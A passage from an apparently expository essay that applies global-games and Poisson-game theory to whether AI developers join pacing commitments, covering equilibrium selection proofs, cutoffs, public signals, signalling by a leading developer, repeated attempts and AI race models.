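The proof begins with the extreme estimates. If a developer's estimate is below 1.07 by more than the maximum error, it knows the field is too small for joining to be worthwhile, even if all strategic developers join. If the estimate is above 6.41 by more than the maximum error, the committed joiners alone make joining worthwhile. Both conclusions hold whatever the developer believes about the others' strategies.

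Next, suppose that all the other strategic developers use some cutoff *c*, and consider a developer whose own estimate is exactly *c*. Let *d* be its error, so that *n* = *c* − *d*, and let *h* be the share of strategic developers that receive higher estimates. With uniform errors, *h* = (ε − *d*) / 2ε. The number of other developers that join is then Poisson with mean

(c − d)(ph + r)

Raising *c* makes the field larger without changing the probability of any error *d* or the share *h* that goes with it. The developer therefore expects more joiners for every possible error, so its average payoff from joining rises steadily with *c*. This payoff is below *v* when *c* is very low and above *v* when *c* is very high, so it equals *v* at exactly one cutoff.

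That cutoff is an equilibrium. A developer with an estimate above the cutoff would gain by joining even if only those with estimates higher than its own joined, and in fact some with lower estimates join too. By the same reasoning, a developer with an estimate below the cutoff does better to stay out.

The remaining step is to rule out equilibria in which developers join at some estimates, stay out at higher ones and join again at even higher ones. Suppose such an equilibrium exists. Let *a* be the highest estimate below which every strategic developer stays out, and *b* the lowest estimate above which every one of them joins, so *a* is less than *b*. Because payoffs change continuously with the estimate, a developer is indifferent at *a* and *b*, where the payoff from joining equals *v*.

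No developer with an estimate below *a* joins, and some with estimates above *a* may not join either. If everyone above *a* joined, a developer at *a* would get at least *v* from joining. Every developer with an estimate above *b* joins, and some with estimates below *b* may join too. If only those above *b* joined, a developer at *b* would get at most *v* from joining. A developer at a cutoff of *b* would thus get no more from joining than a developer at a cutoff of *a*. But *b* is higher than *a*, and the previous step showed that the payoff rises with the cutoff. This contradiction means that no other equilibrium exists.

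De Sinopoli and colleagues note that they could instead have removed dominated strategies step by step, as van Damme and Carlsson did. That method works well in games with strategic complements because, as Vives and Vravosinos (2024) explain in *Strategic complementarity in games*, the highest and lowest equilibria are also the highest and lowest strategies that survive repeated removal, so if there is only one equilibrium, only it survives.

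Suppose errors are tiny and every developer with an estimate above 6.41 joins while the rest stay out. A developer with an estimate of 6.41 then gets about 0.91 from joining, well above 0.6, so developers with slightly lower estimates should join too. If instead everyone above 1.07 joins, a developer at 1.07 gets only about 0.40, so those with slightly higher estimates should stay out. Repeating these adjustments lowers the first threshold and raises the second until they meet at the cutoff.

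The paper also explains the result in a way a referee suggested. The game is strategically equivalent to an ordinary global game with a continuum of players, meaning so many that no single one affects the total. This holds because of environmental equivalence, which means that, once *n* is given, a developer's own participation does not change the number of others it expects.

### What a developer at the cutoff believes

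Calculating the cutoff requires knowing how likely a developer whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff thinks it is that each possible number of others will join. Suppose there are *y* other strategic developers. Those with higher estimates join and those with lower estimates do not. For the developer at the cutoff, the chance that exactly *z* of the others have higher estimates is 1/(*y* + 1) for every *z* from 0 to *y*.

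This is because a developer can't tell from its estimate whether it has guessed high or low compared with the others. All values of *n* were equally likely beforehand, so an estimate of 3 is as likely to come from overestimating 2.95 as from underestimating 3.05. There are *y* + 1 strategic developers, including this one. Their errors are independent draws from the same distribution, so each developer is equally likely to have the highest estimate, the second highest, and so on. With three others, the chance that none of them has a higher estimate is 1/4, and so is the chance that all three do.

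If one other member is enough, joining fails only when there are no committed joiners and no other strategic developer has a higher estimate. As errors shrink to zero, the number of other strategic developers becomes Poisson with mean *np*, so the second of these events has probability

Σ [e^(−np) (np)^y / y!] × 1/(y + 1) = (1 − e^(−np)) / (np)

where the sum runs over all *y* from 0 upwards. It simplifies because dividing by both *y*! and *y* + 1 is the same as dividing by (*y* + 1)!, which turns each term into the next Poisson probability divided by *np*. The number of committed joiners is independent of this, and is zero with probability e^(−nr). A developer at the cutoff is indifferent when the chance of failure equals 1 − *v*:

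[(1 − e^(−np)) / (np)] × e^(−nr) = 1 − v

With *v* = 0.6 and the shares above, the solution is *n* ≈ 2.00. At that size, the two factors on the left are about 0.53 and 0.75, which multiply to 0.40. In the limit, all strategic developers stay out if the expected field is below two and all join if it is above two. The expected number of joiners therefore jumps from about 0.29 to 1.71 as *n* passes the cutoff.

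De Sinopoli and colleagues also vary the example. If *v* rises to 0.7, staying out becomes more attractive and the cutoff rises to 2.711. If the share of committed joiners doubles to 2/7 and *p* falls to 4/7, the cutoff falls to 1.669. With the original shares and two other members required, the cutoff is 4.437. The table below uses the same method in its last two rows and third column.

| Others needed | Cutoff when *v* = 0.6 | With *n* = 6, developers join if *v* is below | Prediction for *n* = 6, *v* = 0.6 |
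|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.90 | Join |
| 2 | 4.44 | 0.73 | Join |
| 3 | 6.84 | 0.53 | Stay out |
| 4 | 9.22 | 0.36 | Stay out |

For a field averaging six developers, every row had three equilibria before the disturbance and now has one. The third column roughly indicates how firm each prediction is. A private reporting club that needs only one partner would form even if staying out were worth 0.85. When three partners are needed, a fall in *v* from 0.6 to 0.5 would reverse the prediction, so an analyst would need to know the payoffs fairly accurately to use it.

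The result also assumes that developers' estimates tell them nothing about their rank, which may not hold for real developers. A developer with an estimate far above anything it had thought possible would suspect that it had overestimated, and the 1/(*y* + 1) rule would no longer be exact for larger errors. De Sinopoli and colleagues say that they use uniform errors only for concreteness, and that their qualitative results also hold for other continuous error distributions when all values of *n* are equally likely beforehand. For more general games, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003), in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, prove that one outcome survives with any number of players and actions, but that which outcome survives may depend on fine details of the errors.

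### Why some developers must be committed

The disturbed game needs a positive share of committed joiners. Without them, no estimate would be high enough to make joining the best choice regardless of what the other strategic developers did. Everyone staying out at every estimate would then be an equilibrium, and the argument that works down from high estimates would have no starting point.

If the original game has no committed joiners, De Sinopoli and colleagues add a small share ρ of them. They first shrink the errors to zero, which gives a cutoff for each value of ρ, and then shrink ρ to zero. If the original share *r* is already positive, they can set ρ equal to *r* from the start and only need to shrink the errors.

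Reversing the order would break the argument when *r* = 0, because once ρ is zero, everybody staying out is an equilibrium however small the errors are. In the original order, the method still selects joining in large enough fields. If the share of committed outsiders remains 1/7 and all other developers are strategic, the limiting cutoff is about 2.60. So the theorem can select joining in a game that has no committed joiners, provided that developers cannot completely rule them out.

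Developers must also consider it possible that the field is large enough for the committed joiners alone to make joining worthwhile. If one developer in seven is a committed joiner, the possible values of *n* only have to extend a little beyond 6.41, which seems plausible. If one in a hundred is, they have to extend beyond about 92. In that case, if every AI developer knew that the expected number of serious developers could not exceed thirty, everybody staying out would remain an equilibrium. The result therefore holds mathematically even with a tiny share of committed joiners, but it then depends on field sizes that developers may have good reason to rule out.

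De Sinopoli and colleagues illustrate the role of committed players with a protest that may turn into a riot. Some activists are certain to riot, while other protesters will join only if enough people riot to overwhelm the police. These undecided protesters riot if they expect a large enough crowd. The activists can influence the outcome even if too few turn up to overwhelm the police by themselves, because their influence depends on what people would do in a larger crowd.

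### When the coalition needs everyone

De Sinopoli and colleagues explain in a remark that their method still selects one equilibrium for a unanimity coalition, but players now join below the cutoff and stay out above it. The disturbed game now needs some committed outsiders, so that staying out is always best when the field is very large. The remark gives no numerical example for developers or subscribers, so the figures below apply the method to the earlier payoffs.

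Strategic developers now stay out if their estimates are above the cutoff. For a developer exactly at the cutoff, joining pays 1 if there are no committed outsiders and no other strategic developer has a higher estimate. The condition is

[(1 − e^(−np)) / (np)] × e^(−ns) = v

With *v* = 0.6, *p* = 5/7 and *s* = 1/7, the cutoff is about 1.07. It is almost the same as the lower end of the range with several equilibria in the critical-mass game, but this is a coincidence. The unanimity game has several equilibria between about 0.60 and 3.58, and the method selects joining only in the small part of that range below 1.07. At the cutoff, a participant has a 34 percent chance of being the only developer.

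The next table shows that a larger field has opposite effects on the two coalitions. For each *n*, it gives the payoff from joining for a developer at a cutoff of *n*. The method selects joining only if this payoff exceeds 0.6.

| Expected field size (*n*) | One other member is enough | Nobody may stay out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
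| 12 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The payoffs in each row add up to 1 because committed joiners and committed outsiders are equally common in this example.

If the share of committed outsiders shrinks to zero and those developers become strategic, the cutoff rises only to about 1.31. With no committed outsiders, joining is an equilibrium of the undisturbed game in a field of any size, but the method rejects it in all but the smallest fields if there is even the slightest possibility of committed outsiders.

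Allowing holdouts helps more. With six developers expected, joining became an equilibrium once the coalition could tolerate one holdout, but the theorem would select joining only if the coalition could tolerate three. The payoff from joining for a developer at the cutoff is 0.27 with one permitted holdout, 0.47 with two and 0.64 with three. A pause that fails if more than one developer carries on could therefore be stable once established without being the outcome this theory predicts.

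The same calculation applies to the racketeering case, where suspects deny the crime only if they are at least 5/6 sure that nobody else will confess. If one suspect in seven is certain to confess and one in seven is certain to deny, the method selects confession whenever the expected number of suspects is above about 0.37. Without the method, that number had to exceed 1.28 before confession was the only prediction. A prosecutor who could keep suspects slightly unsure of how many others were being questioned would therefore need fewer suspects to get confessions.

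### When outsiders benefit too

De Sinopoli and colleagues assume that a developer's payoff from staying out does not depend on what the others do. They then relax this assumption under two conditions. First, staying out must always be best at some field sizes and, if there are committed joiners, joining must always be best at some other field sizes. Second, the gain from joining rather than staying out must rise continuously with the expected number of joiners.

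The conditions therefore allow outsiders to benefit from the coalition, as long as additional joiners do not reduce the advantage of being a member. Suppose one other member is enough, but a developer that stays out now gets 0.8 instead of 0.6 if anybody else joins, perhaps because it faces a slower competitor. Compared with staying out, joining loses 0.6 if nobody else joins and gains 0.2 otherwise, so the conditions still hold. A developer must now be 75 percent sure of having a partner, and the cutoff rises from 2.00 to about 3.19. If the outsider gets 0.9, the cutoff is about 4.8. If it gets 1 or more, joining is never better than staying out, and there is no equilibrium with joining for the method to select.

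The shared incident-reporting system does not meet the conditions. When two members are needed and joining costs 0.2, the gain from joining falls once a developer expects more than one other to join. If there are very many developers and some are committed to joining, a strategic developer does best by staying out, whatever the other strategic developers do, because others are almost certain to run the system.

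A rule that strategic developers join whenever their estimates exceed a single cutoff would not work in this game. In the example with six expected developers, of whom on average one is a committed joiner and four are strategic, a strategic developer with an estimate well above the cutoff would expect about five others to join if they followed this rule. Its chance of being pivotal would be only about 3 percent, so it would stay out. Making members pay only if the coalition forms does not solve the problem, because a developer that turns out not to be needed still loses by joining.

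The same difficulty arises in ordinary global games. *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* notes that the general results for many players and actions were for strategic complements. This hardly matters when the reporting system needs only one member, because the Poisson game already has a single equilibrium. But if the system needs two, the theorem can't be used to determine whether the outcome is failure or high participation. Enough committed joiners can settle the outcome without relying on private estimates, as they did when there was one on average.

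### Ranking equilibria by critical mass

*Beyond dominance and Nash* (Kalai and Kalai, 2024) compares equilibria without using private estimates. An equilibrium's critical mass is the smallest number of players who must follow it for following it to be a best response for everyone, whatever the remaining players do. A critical mass of 1 means that each player's strategy is best regardless of what the others do, and every Nash equilibrium has a critical mass no larger than the number of players. Subtracting the critical mass from the number of players gives the equilibrium's resilience, the largest number of players who can defect without giving anyone else a reason to defect.

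Six known developers that want to know whether to form a members-only coalition would face these numbers:

| Others needed | Critical mass of "all join" | Critical mass of "all stay out" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 (everyone) | 6 | 2 |

If joining is worthwhile with just one partner, a single developer that joins gives all the others a reason to join, so "all stay out" has no resilience. Kalai and Kalai give the example of a party that each guest wants to attend unless no one else will be there. If joining is worthwhile only when everyone joins, a single holdout gives the rest a reason to leave. Their example of this case is a team bonus that is paid only if every worker makes an extra effort.

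With twelve developers instead of six, "all join" still has a critical mass of 2 in the first row, but that of "all stay out" rises to 12. In the last row, "all join" has a critical mass of 12 and "all stay out" has 2. The ranking therefore agrees with the theorem on the direction of the effect of field size. For six developers and *v* = 0.6, both methods favour joining when one or two partners are needed and staying out when four are needed, but the ranking gives a tie at three.

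This similarity is easy to explain when the number of players is known. Suppose there are *N* developers and joining succeeds only if at least *k* others also join. Under van Damme and Carlsson's rule, all numbers of other joiners from 0 to *N* − 1 are equally likely, so the chance that at least *k* others join is 1 − *k*/*N*. Developers join if *v* is below this chance. The critical mass of "all join" is *k* + 1 and that of "all stay out" is *N* − *k* + 1, so the first is smaller when *k* is less than *N*/2. Van Damme and Carlsson's rule gives the same condition for joining when *v* = 0.5. Choosing the equilibrium with the smaller critical mass therefore amounts to assuming that staying out is worth half as much as success in every game of this kind.

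The ranking ignores *v* because it depends only on which action is best in each situation, not on how much better it is. In the original slowdown game with five developers, "all stay out" has a critical mass of 3 and "all join" has 4, whether the payoff from staying out is 0.6 or 0.1. Van Damme and Carlsson's rule selects joining when that payoff is 0.1, which seems more sensible because a developer then risks very little by joining. Kalai and Kalai acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish an example in which one action could bring an enormous gain at the risk of a tiny loss from one in which the sizes are reversed. Nash equilibrium and dominance have the same limitation.

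Critical mass is more useful for estimating how hard it is to move players from one equilibrium to another. In one of Kalai and Kalai's examples, twelve passengers each take a $100 taxi although they could share a van that costs $180. The van company offers one of them a voucher for any cost above $50. That passenger chooses the van, so the van becomes the best choice for everybody else. All twelve then pay $15, and the company never has to honour the voucher. If the van costs $1,000, nine passengers need vouchers, and they must all trust the scheme.

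A government could make a similar offer to AI developers by promising to compensate the first members of a coalition if too few others joined. When one partner is enough, a guarantee to one known company might suffice and cost nothing. When everyone is needed, the government would have to persuade all but one of the developers, and it could not persuade developers it had never heard of.

Kalai and Kalai's method requires a known number of players. They suggest that indices based on critical mass could be useful where the number is not fixed, but leave this to future work. They also count all players equally, and mention different weights as another possible extension. Weights might matter in cases like their example of a single chip producer that chooses between two designs, where every other company wants to use the design it chooses. If the producer switches, all the users want to follow,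 so the equilibrium has no resilience however many users there are. With three producers, where each user wants to match the majority, one producer can switch without giving anyone else a reason to.

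## Conditions under which several outcomes return

The selection theorem assumes that developers learn about the field only through private estimates whose errors are independent. Real developers also read the same news, watch one another and get more than one chance to sign. Any of these can bring back several equilibria, even when private estimates are very accurate.

### Estimates that everybody can see

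Suppose that developers do not know the share θ of them that must join a pacing commitment for it to work. Joining is worth 1 if at least that share joins and 0 otherwise, while staying out is worth 0.6. If θ is below zero, joining is better whatever the others do, and if θ is above 1, staying out is always better. Each developer has a private estimate of θ, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. All developers also see the same public estimate *z*, perhaps from a government report, with an error of standard deviation τ.

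Angeletos and Werning study this game in *Crises and Prices*, with speculators who attack a currency instead of developers who join a coalition. The game has a continuum of players, and Angeletos and Werning credit the basic result to Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin.

Developers join if their private estimates are below some cutoff. Let *T* be the largest value of θ at which enough of them then join. In equilibrium, when θ equals *T*, the share of developers with estimates below the cutoff must be exactly *T*. A developer whose estimate is at the cutoff must also think that the chance of success is exactly 0.6. Combining the two conditions, and writing *R* for σ/τ², gives

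Φ⁻¹(T) − R × T = √(1 + σ²/τ²) × Φ⁻¹(0.4) − R × z

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The right side does not depend on *T*. On the left, Φ⁻¹ has a slope of at least √(2π) ≈ 2.51, so if *R* is no greater than 2.51, the left side rises throughout and there is exactly one solution. If *R* is greater, the left side falls over a middle range, and some public estimates then give three solutions. Economists usually state this condition in terms of precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. *R* is the public precision divided by the square root of the private precision.

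If the public standard deviation is 0.5, the outcome is unique for every public estimate only if the private standard deviation is at most 2.51 × 0.25 ≈ 0.63. The table gives *T* for three public estimates.

| Public estimate of θ | Private estimates almost exact | Private standard deviation 0.5 | Private standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.03, 0.50 or 0.97 |
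| 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

The last column has several equilibria whenever the public estimate is between about 0.27 and 0.45. At an estimate of 0.36, the commitment may fail even if it needs only a twentieth of developers, or succeed even if it needs nineteen twentieths. The middle column has one outcome per row, but lowering the public estimate from 0.36 to 0.26 still nearly doubles *T*, and raising it to 0.46 halves *T*.

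Worse private information produces more equilibria because it makes developers easier for one another to predict. A developer with a poor private estimate relies mainly on the public one and knows that the others do too. If they all expect one another to find a public estimate of 0.36 encouraging, nearly all of them join, and if they expect one another to find it discouraging, hardly any do. Developers with accurate private estimates rely on different numbers, so they are harder to predict.

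Public information also undermines the earlier rule about ranks, because a developer whose private estimate is well above the public one expects most others to have lower estimates than its own.

Nobody seems to have published an equivalent theorem for Poisson games. But De Sinopoli and colleagues' game is equivalent to one with a continuum of players once the expected field size *n* is given, so a similar trade-off should arise. In their example where one partner is enough, the cutoff is 2.00. If everyone also sees a public estimate that *n* is 2, with a standard deviation of 0.25, a rough calculation for small normal errors gives three possible cutoffs when the private standard deviation is above about 0.07. If the public estimate were exact, developers would be playing the original game, which has three equilibria.

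### Counts and prices

Angeletos and Werning's main argument is that the quality of public information depends on the quality of private information. When people know more privately, their actions reveal more, so any public record of those actions becomes more accurate. This weakens the obvious defence that private information is often much better than public information.

In one version of their model, everyone sees a noisy public signal of the share of players who are acting, like a running count of signatures. The error in what players learn about θ from this signal is proportional to the private error. Halving σ therefore halves τ, which doubles *R* because *R* is σ/τ². The equilibrium is now unique only if private information is imprecise enough. If the public signal is so noisy that a true share of 50 percent typically appears as between 31 and 69 percent, there are several equilibria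 whenever the private standard deviation is below about 1.6.

Here each developer has only one sensible response to any given count, but more than one count can be consistent with those responses. A high count leads developers to join, which produces a high count, and a low count sustains itself in the same way.

Taken literally, this version has players responding to actions that others are taking at the same moment. Angeletos and Werning acknowledge that this conflicts with standard game theory, but say they get similar results from a variant in which some players move early and others see a noisy signal of those moves. That variant also better describes a statement that collects signatures over several weeks.

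Market prices can also bring back several outcomes. In another version of the model, players first trade an asset whose return depends on how many of them later attack, and the price itself can take several values. A prediction market on whether a pacing commitment will take effect might work like this. A high price would encourage developers to join, which would make the commitment more likely to take effect and so support the high price.

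These results depend on how private information reaches the public. If the price contains noise that does not shrink as private estimates improve, a single outcome can return once those estimates are accurate enough. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, list endogenous public information among recent criticisms of global games. They also note that we may not know what the noisy signals are in real life, which would make it hard to tell whether public or private signals are more precise. We have no measurement of the precision of either for AI developers.

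### When one developer moves first

A leading developer may know more than the others about whether a commitment can last, and may act before they do. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2006), in *Signaling in a Global Game*, study a policy maker who defends an existing arrangement, such as a fixed exchange rate, against people who might attack it. Here the arrangement is a pacing commitment that all the developers have joined, and attacking it means leaving. The commitment collapses if the share of developers that leave exceeds its strength. A developer that leaves gains 0.4 if the commitment collapses, because it got ahead early, and loses 0.6 if the commitment survives.

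The leader knows the strength of the commitment, while the others have only private estimates. Before the others decide, the leader can take a costly step that makes leaving less attractive, such as paying for inspections. If the leader does nothing, the commitment collapses whenever its strength is below 0.4.

In one equilibrium, the others ignore such steps, so the leader never takes one. In many other equilibria, everyone stays if the leader takes a large enough step. The leader then acts only when the commitment's strength is in a middle range, because a very weak commitment is not worth defending and a strong one survives without the step. The others therefore learn from the step that the strength is in this range, which lets them coordinate on staying.

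The equilibria differ in how large a step developers expect before they are reassured. If a small step is enough, even a weak commitment survives. The strength below which the commitment collapses can be anything between 0 and 0.4, however accurate the private estimates are. This result requires both signalling and coordination. Accurate private estimates would leave a single outcome if the leader had to act before learning the strength, or faced only one other player.

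Letting each developer see the leader's step slightly differently does little to rule out several outcomes. Angeletos and colleagues find that players can still coordinate on different readings of the same private signals. Several outcomes can also return when the step doesn't affect anyone else's payoff, as when a leader publicly wastes money.

A developer that slows down first to start a new commitment differs slightly from the paper's policy maker, who resists joint action rather than encouraging it, but the mechanism probably still applies. When Anthropic postponed its training run, rivals could have read the delay as a sign that it expected others to follow, or as a decision it would have made anyway. If they all expected one another to read it the first way, the delay was much more likely to get them to join. Anthropic could say which reading it intended, but it could not choose how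 rivals read the delay.

Some of the theory's predictions still hold in every equilibrium. *Coordination and Policy Traps*, an earlier version of the paper by Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, finds that collapse never becomes more likely as the arrangement gets stronger, and that the policy maker takes steps that require a sacrifice only when the arrangement's strength is in a small middle range. This range shrinks as private information improves. A sacrifice by a leading developer would therefore suggest that the outcome is in doubt. The other developers would learn little if the leader made no sacrifice, because leaders do nothing both when success is assured and when it is hopeless.

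### A commitment that stays open for signature

If a commitment attracts too few members this year, developers can propose it again next year. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) analyzes a game like the one at the start of this section, repeated until an attempt succeeds. After each failed attempt, players know that it failed but not how many others took part, and they receive new private information about θ.

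The first attempt has a single outcome if private estimates are accurate enough relative to the developers' shared initial belief about θ. Suppose that this belief has a mean of 0.46 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and that private estimates also have a standard deviation of 0.5. The shared belief plays the same role as the public estimate in the table, so the first attempt succeeds only if θ is below 0.18.

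If the attempt fails, it becomes common knowledge that θ is above 0.18. No developer can then have an estimate so favourable that it would join regardless of what the others did. The argument for a single outcome starts from such a developer, so it no longer applies. It is always an equilibrium for no developer to try again, and if no new information arrived, that would be the only equilibrium.

New private information makes further attempts possible because developers then give less weight to their pessimistic starting belief. As their estimates become almost exact, the value of θ at which an attempt can succeed rises towards 0.40. A second attempt could then work for some values of θ between 0.18 and 0.40. It might come in the second year, the fifth or never, depending on when developers expect one another to try. Angeletos and colleagues prove that if the starting belief is pessimistic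 enough, there are arbitrarily many equilibria, which differ in the number and timing of attempts.

If developers instead start out optimistic, with a shared mean of 0.26, the first attempt succeeds for any θ up to 0.70, so its failure shows that θ is higher than that. Once private estimates are accurate, nobody will try again, because developers would join only if θ were below 0.40 even if they hadn't seen the failure. More generally, the more willing developers are to join one attempt, the more its failure discourages them from joining the next.

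The multiplicity is also limited. In the pessimistic example, no later attempt can succeed if θ is above 0.40, although if θ were common knowledge, everyone joining would be an equilibrium for any θ up to 1.

Selection of a single outcome may return if θ itself changes between attempts in ways that nobody fully observes. An old failure is then weaker evidence about the present, and some developers may again have such favourable estimates that they would join regardless of what others do. Accurate private information can then leave one outcome in a given period. Angeletos and colleagues accept this, but show that their equilibria still hold approximately when the changes are small. In AI, two years may bring new rivals and much more capable models, so the failure of a commitment that old could be almost irrelevant, while a failure last month would be more informative.

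Real signatures also differ from the actions in this model because a developer that signs a treaty usually stays on the list, where the others can see it. An extension of the model in which players see noisy signals of how many took part in past attempts adds a snowball effect. A failed attempt that nearly succeeded could therefore encourage developers, while one that attracted hardly anyone would discourage them further.

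### Other small doubts select other outcomes

The selection theorem disturbs the game by giving developers slightly different estimates of the expected field size. Weinstein and Yildiz show in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* that other disturbances, equally small in one sense, can select other outcomes.

Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game illustrates this. Two developers each consider joining a coalition. A developer that joins gets 1 if the other also joins and 0 if it doesn't. Staying out is worth either 0.6 or 1.4, with equal probability, and if it is worth 1.4, neither should join. Only developer A learns which value applies. If it is 0.6, A's computer automatically sends B a message, B's computer confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 50 percent chance of getting lost, which ends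 the exchange.

If B receives nothing, it thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the value is 1.4 and that A will stay out. Its chance of finding a partner is at most 1/3, so B stays out too. If A knows the value is 0.6 but gets no confirmation, A's message is twice as likely to have been lost as B's reply. A therefore thinks there is a 2/3 chance that B received nothing, and stays out as well. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages, so neither developer joins even if twenty get through.

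Changing the value of 1.4 to −0.2 makes A certain to join in the unusual case. A developer whose last message went unanswered now thinks there is at least a 2/3 chance that the other will join, which is above 0.6, so both developers always join. In both versions, after twenty messages each developer knows that staying out is worth 0.6, knows that the other knows it, and so on for about twenty levels. The versions differ only in a remote possibility that both developers have all but ruled out, yet the developers stay out in the first version and join in the second.

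The structure theorem generalises this example. An action is rationalizable if a player could choose it while believing that the others act sensibly, believe the same of each other, and so on. In the coordination games above, both joining and staying out are rationalizable when there are several equilibria. Weinstein and Yildiz prove that, for any rationalizable action, an arbitrarily small change in a player's beliefs can make it the only rationalizable action. A change is small if it barely affects beliefs up to some high level of "I know that you know", even if it completely changes beliefs above that level. The action then remains the only rationalizable one after further small changes.

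Any rule for choosing among rationalizable actions can therefore give the wrong answer if the analyst is slightly mistaken about the players' beliefs. Weinstein and Yildiz's *Robust predictions in infinite-horizon games* extends the result to repeated games. The original theorem assumes a finite set of players, so it doesn't apply directly to Poisson games, but there is no obvious reason why a similar result wouldn't hold for them.

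One reply is that some kinds of doubt are more plausible than others. Developers have slightly different ideas of how many rivals they face. It is harder to see why they would agree through twenty levels of belief and have an exotic doubt at the twenty-first. This is a good reason to take the selection theorem seriously, but it relies on judgement about how developers get their information.

Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris make the reply more precise with a stricter definition of a small change. They require the unusual case to be unlikely from the start, whereas in the e-mail game it has a probability of 0.5. Under their definition, as Weinstein and Yildiz describe it, a nearby game can select staying out when staying out is worth 0.6, but no nearby game can select joining. Weinstein and Yildiz answer that this definition suits situations in which players receive their information through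 a known process. They are more interested in situations where players have beliefs about one another but no such process exists.

The theorem also requires a rich set of possibilities, in which every action is dominant for some payoffs that players cannot exclude. *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty* (Penta 2013) argues that this makes the test unnecessarily demanding in many settings. For example, if developers had common knowledge that no rival would join unconditionally, the second version of the e-mail game could not arise. But the selection theorem needs a similar possibility, since it cannot select joining without some chance of committed joiners. So a defender of the selection theorem can't easily answer the criticism by ruling such developers out.

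### Letters, signings and soundings

The organiser of a commitment can partly choose what kind of information developers have. An open letter such as *Pacing the Frontier* gives all of them the same evidence, and its growing list of names is a noisy public count of supporters. Because employees signed it rather than companies, it is better evidence of the mood inside a company than of what the company will do. It could still matter a good deal, because developers that want to coordinate give public evidence more weight than its accuracy alone would justify.

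A public signing makes several equilibria more likely because everyone in the room sees who signs and knows that everyone else has seen it. Whether this is a drawback depends on what developers would do without the signing. In the earlier example with six developers expected, private estimates of the field size lead developers to join if the coalition needs one or two partners, and to stay out if it needs three or four. If it needs three or four, a public signing can add an equilibrium in which they join, and at worst they stay out as before. But it can also bring back an equilibrium in which developers stay out of a coalition that needs only one or two partners.

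Even when several outcomes are possible, developers have a reason to settle on joining. Vives and Vravosinos note that when actions are strategic complements and each player benefits if others do more, the equilibrium with the most activity is best for every player. Developers who meet in public can point to this equilibrium, so a ceremony with a fixed date, a text and a list of names makes it easier to expect, although it cannot guarantee it.

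A government that asks each developer in confidence whether it would join, and tells the others nothing, leaves them with only private information. If it passes assurances back and forth between two companies, it creates something like the e-mail game, in which each confirmation removes one doubt and leaves another. A phone call with both companies on the line would do more to create common knowledge than any number of separate messages. If the government asks every developer and then publishes the total, better private answers make the published number more accurate, and several outcomes become possible again.

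One advantage of soundings is that they can fail without every developer finding out. When a public signing attracts too few developers, all of them learn that the commitment is harder than they had hoped, and the next attempt is less likely to succeed. This suggests asking in private first and holding a signing only if the answers are good. But developers would soon understand the practice, and an invitation would then signal that the organiser expected enough of them to sign.

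## Models of AI races with doubts about rivals

Economists who model AI races usually assume that everyone knows how many developers there are, and often that there are two. Developers in these models may be unsure what a rival has done or what kind of rival it is. They can also act over time or choose a speed, whereas the coalition games offer a single choice between joining and staying out.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that advance a technology at the same pace until each stops for good. As long as either firm continues, a disaster may permanently wipe out both firms' profits, and the risk depends only on how far the more advanced firm has got. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and each keeps earning from what it has built.

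### When each firm sees the other stop

Continuing to race increases a firm's profit but also exposes it to disaster at a rate called the hazard. The firm wants to stop when the hazard overtakes the rate of profit growth. In one of the paper's examples, with numbers from its illustrations, two firms are level and one stands still. The other's profit grows at a rate of 0.8, while the hazard after *t* units of racing is 0.2e^(0.4t). The two rates are equal at *t* ≈ 3.47.

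If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race never goes beyond this point, which is 3.47 in the example. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too, because the hazard now outweighs the gain from going on alone. Either firm can therefore end the race by itself. The lower bound is the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never left the starting line, about 1.91 in the example. Every equilibrium lies between these two bounds.

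With these numbers, the chance of disaster before the race ends is about 44 percent at the lower bound and 78 percent at the upper one. The firms have no trouble coordinating, but competition for profit has already put them in considerable danger.

Several equilibria can lie between the bounds. Fudenberg and Koh show that in at least one of them, a particular firm has the role of stopping first and the other responds. In the example, both then stop together at the upper bound. If profits depended much more on being ahead, the first firm would stop earlier and its rival would carry on for a while. Anonymous developers could not use such roles.

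The upper bound also holds with more than two firms. When one stops, the others see it and can stop in turn, until only one firm is left, and it prefers to stop too. This argument requires the last firm to know that it is the last. A developer that suspects an undiscovered rival can't be sure of that, so the argument probably fails when the number of developers is unknown.

### Waiting for the other to stop first

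Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay averaging 1/ω. The firm doesn't learn when the rival stopped, and a firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing.

The simplest example has a constant hazard of 1. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate 0.5, its rival's progress lowers it at rate 0.25, and the firm discounts future profits at rate 0.1. The hazard exceeds the growth in profit from the start, so each firm would want to stop immediately if the other did. The table gives the payoffs per unit of current profit.

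| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10 |
| Both race forever | 1.176 |
| One firm stops and its rival never does | 0.741 for the firm that stops |

If the rival stops as soon as it hears the news, a firm that stops first gets

0.741 + (10 − 0.741) × ω / (ω + 1.35)

This exceeds 1.176 when ω is above 1/15, that is, when the average delay is shorter than 15 units of time. The race then ends in finite time in every equilibrium. With longer delays, racing forever is an equilibrium, but there are others in which both firms stop.

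A race that nobody stops lasts only one unit of time on average before disaster, so news delayed by fifteen units would usually come too late. But ending the danger is worth so much more than racing that even a small chance of ending it justifies stopping first.

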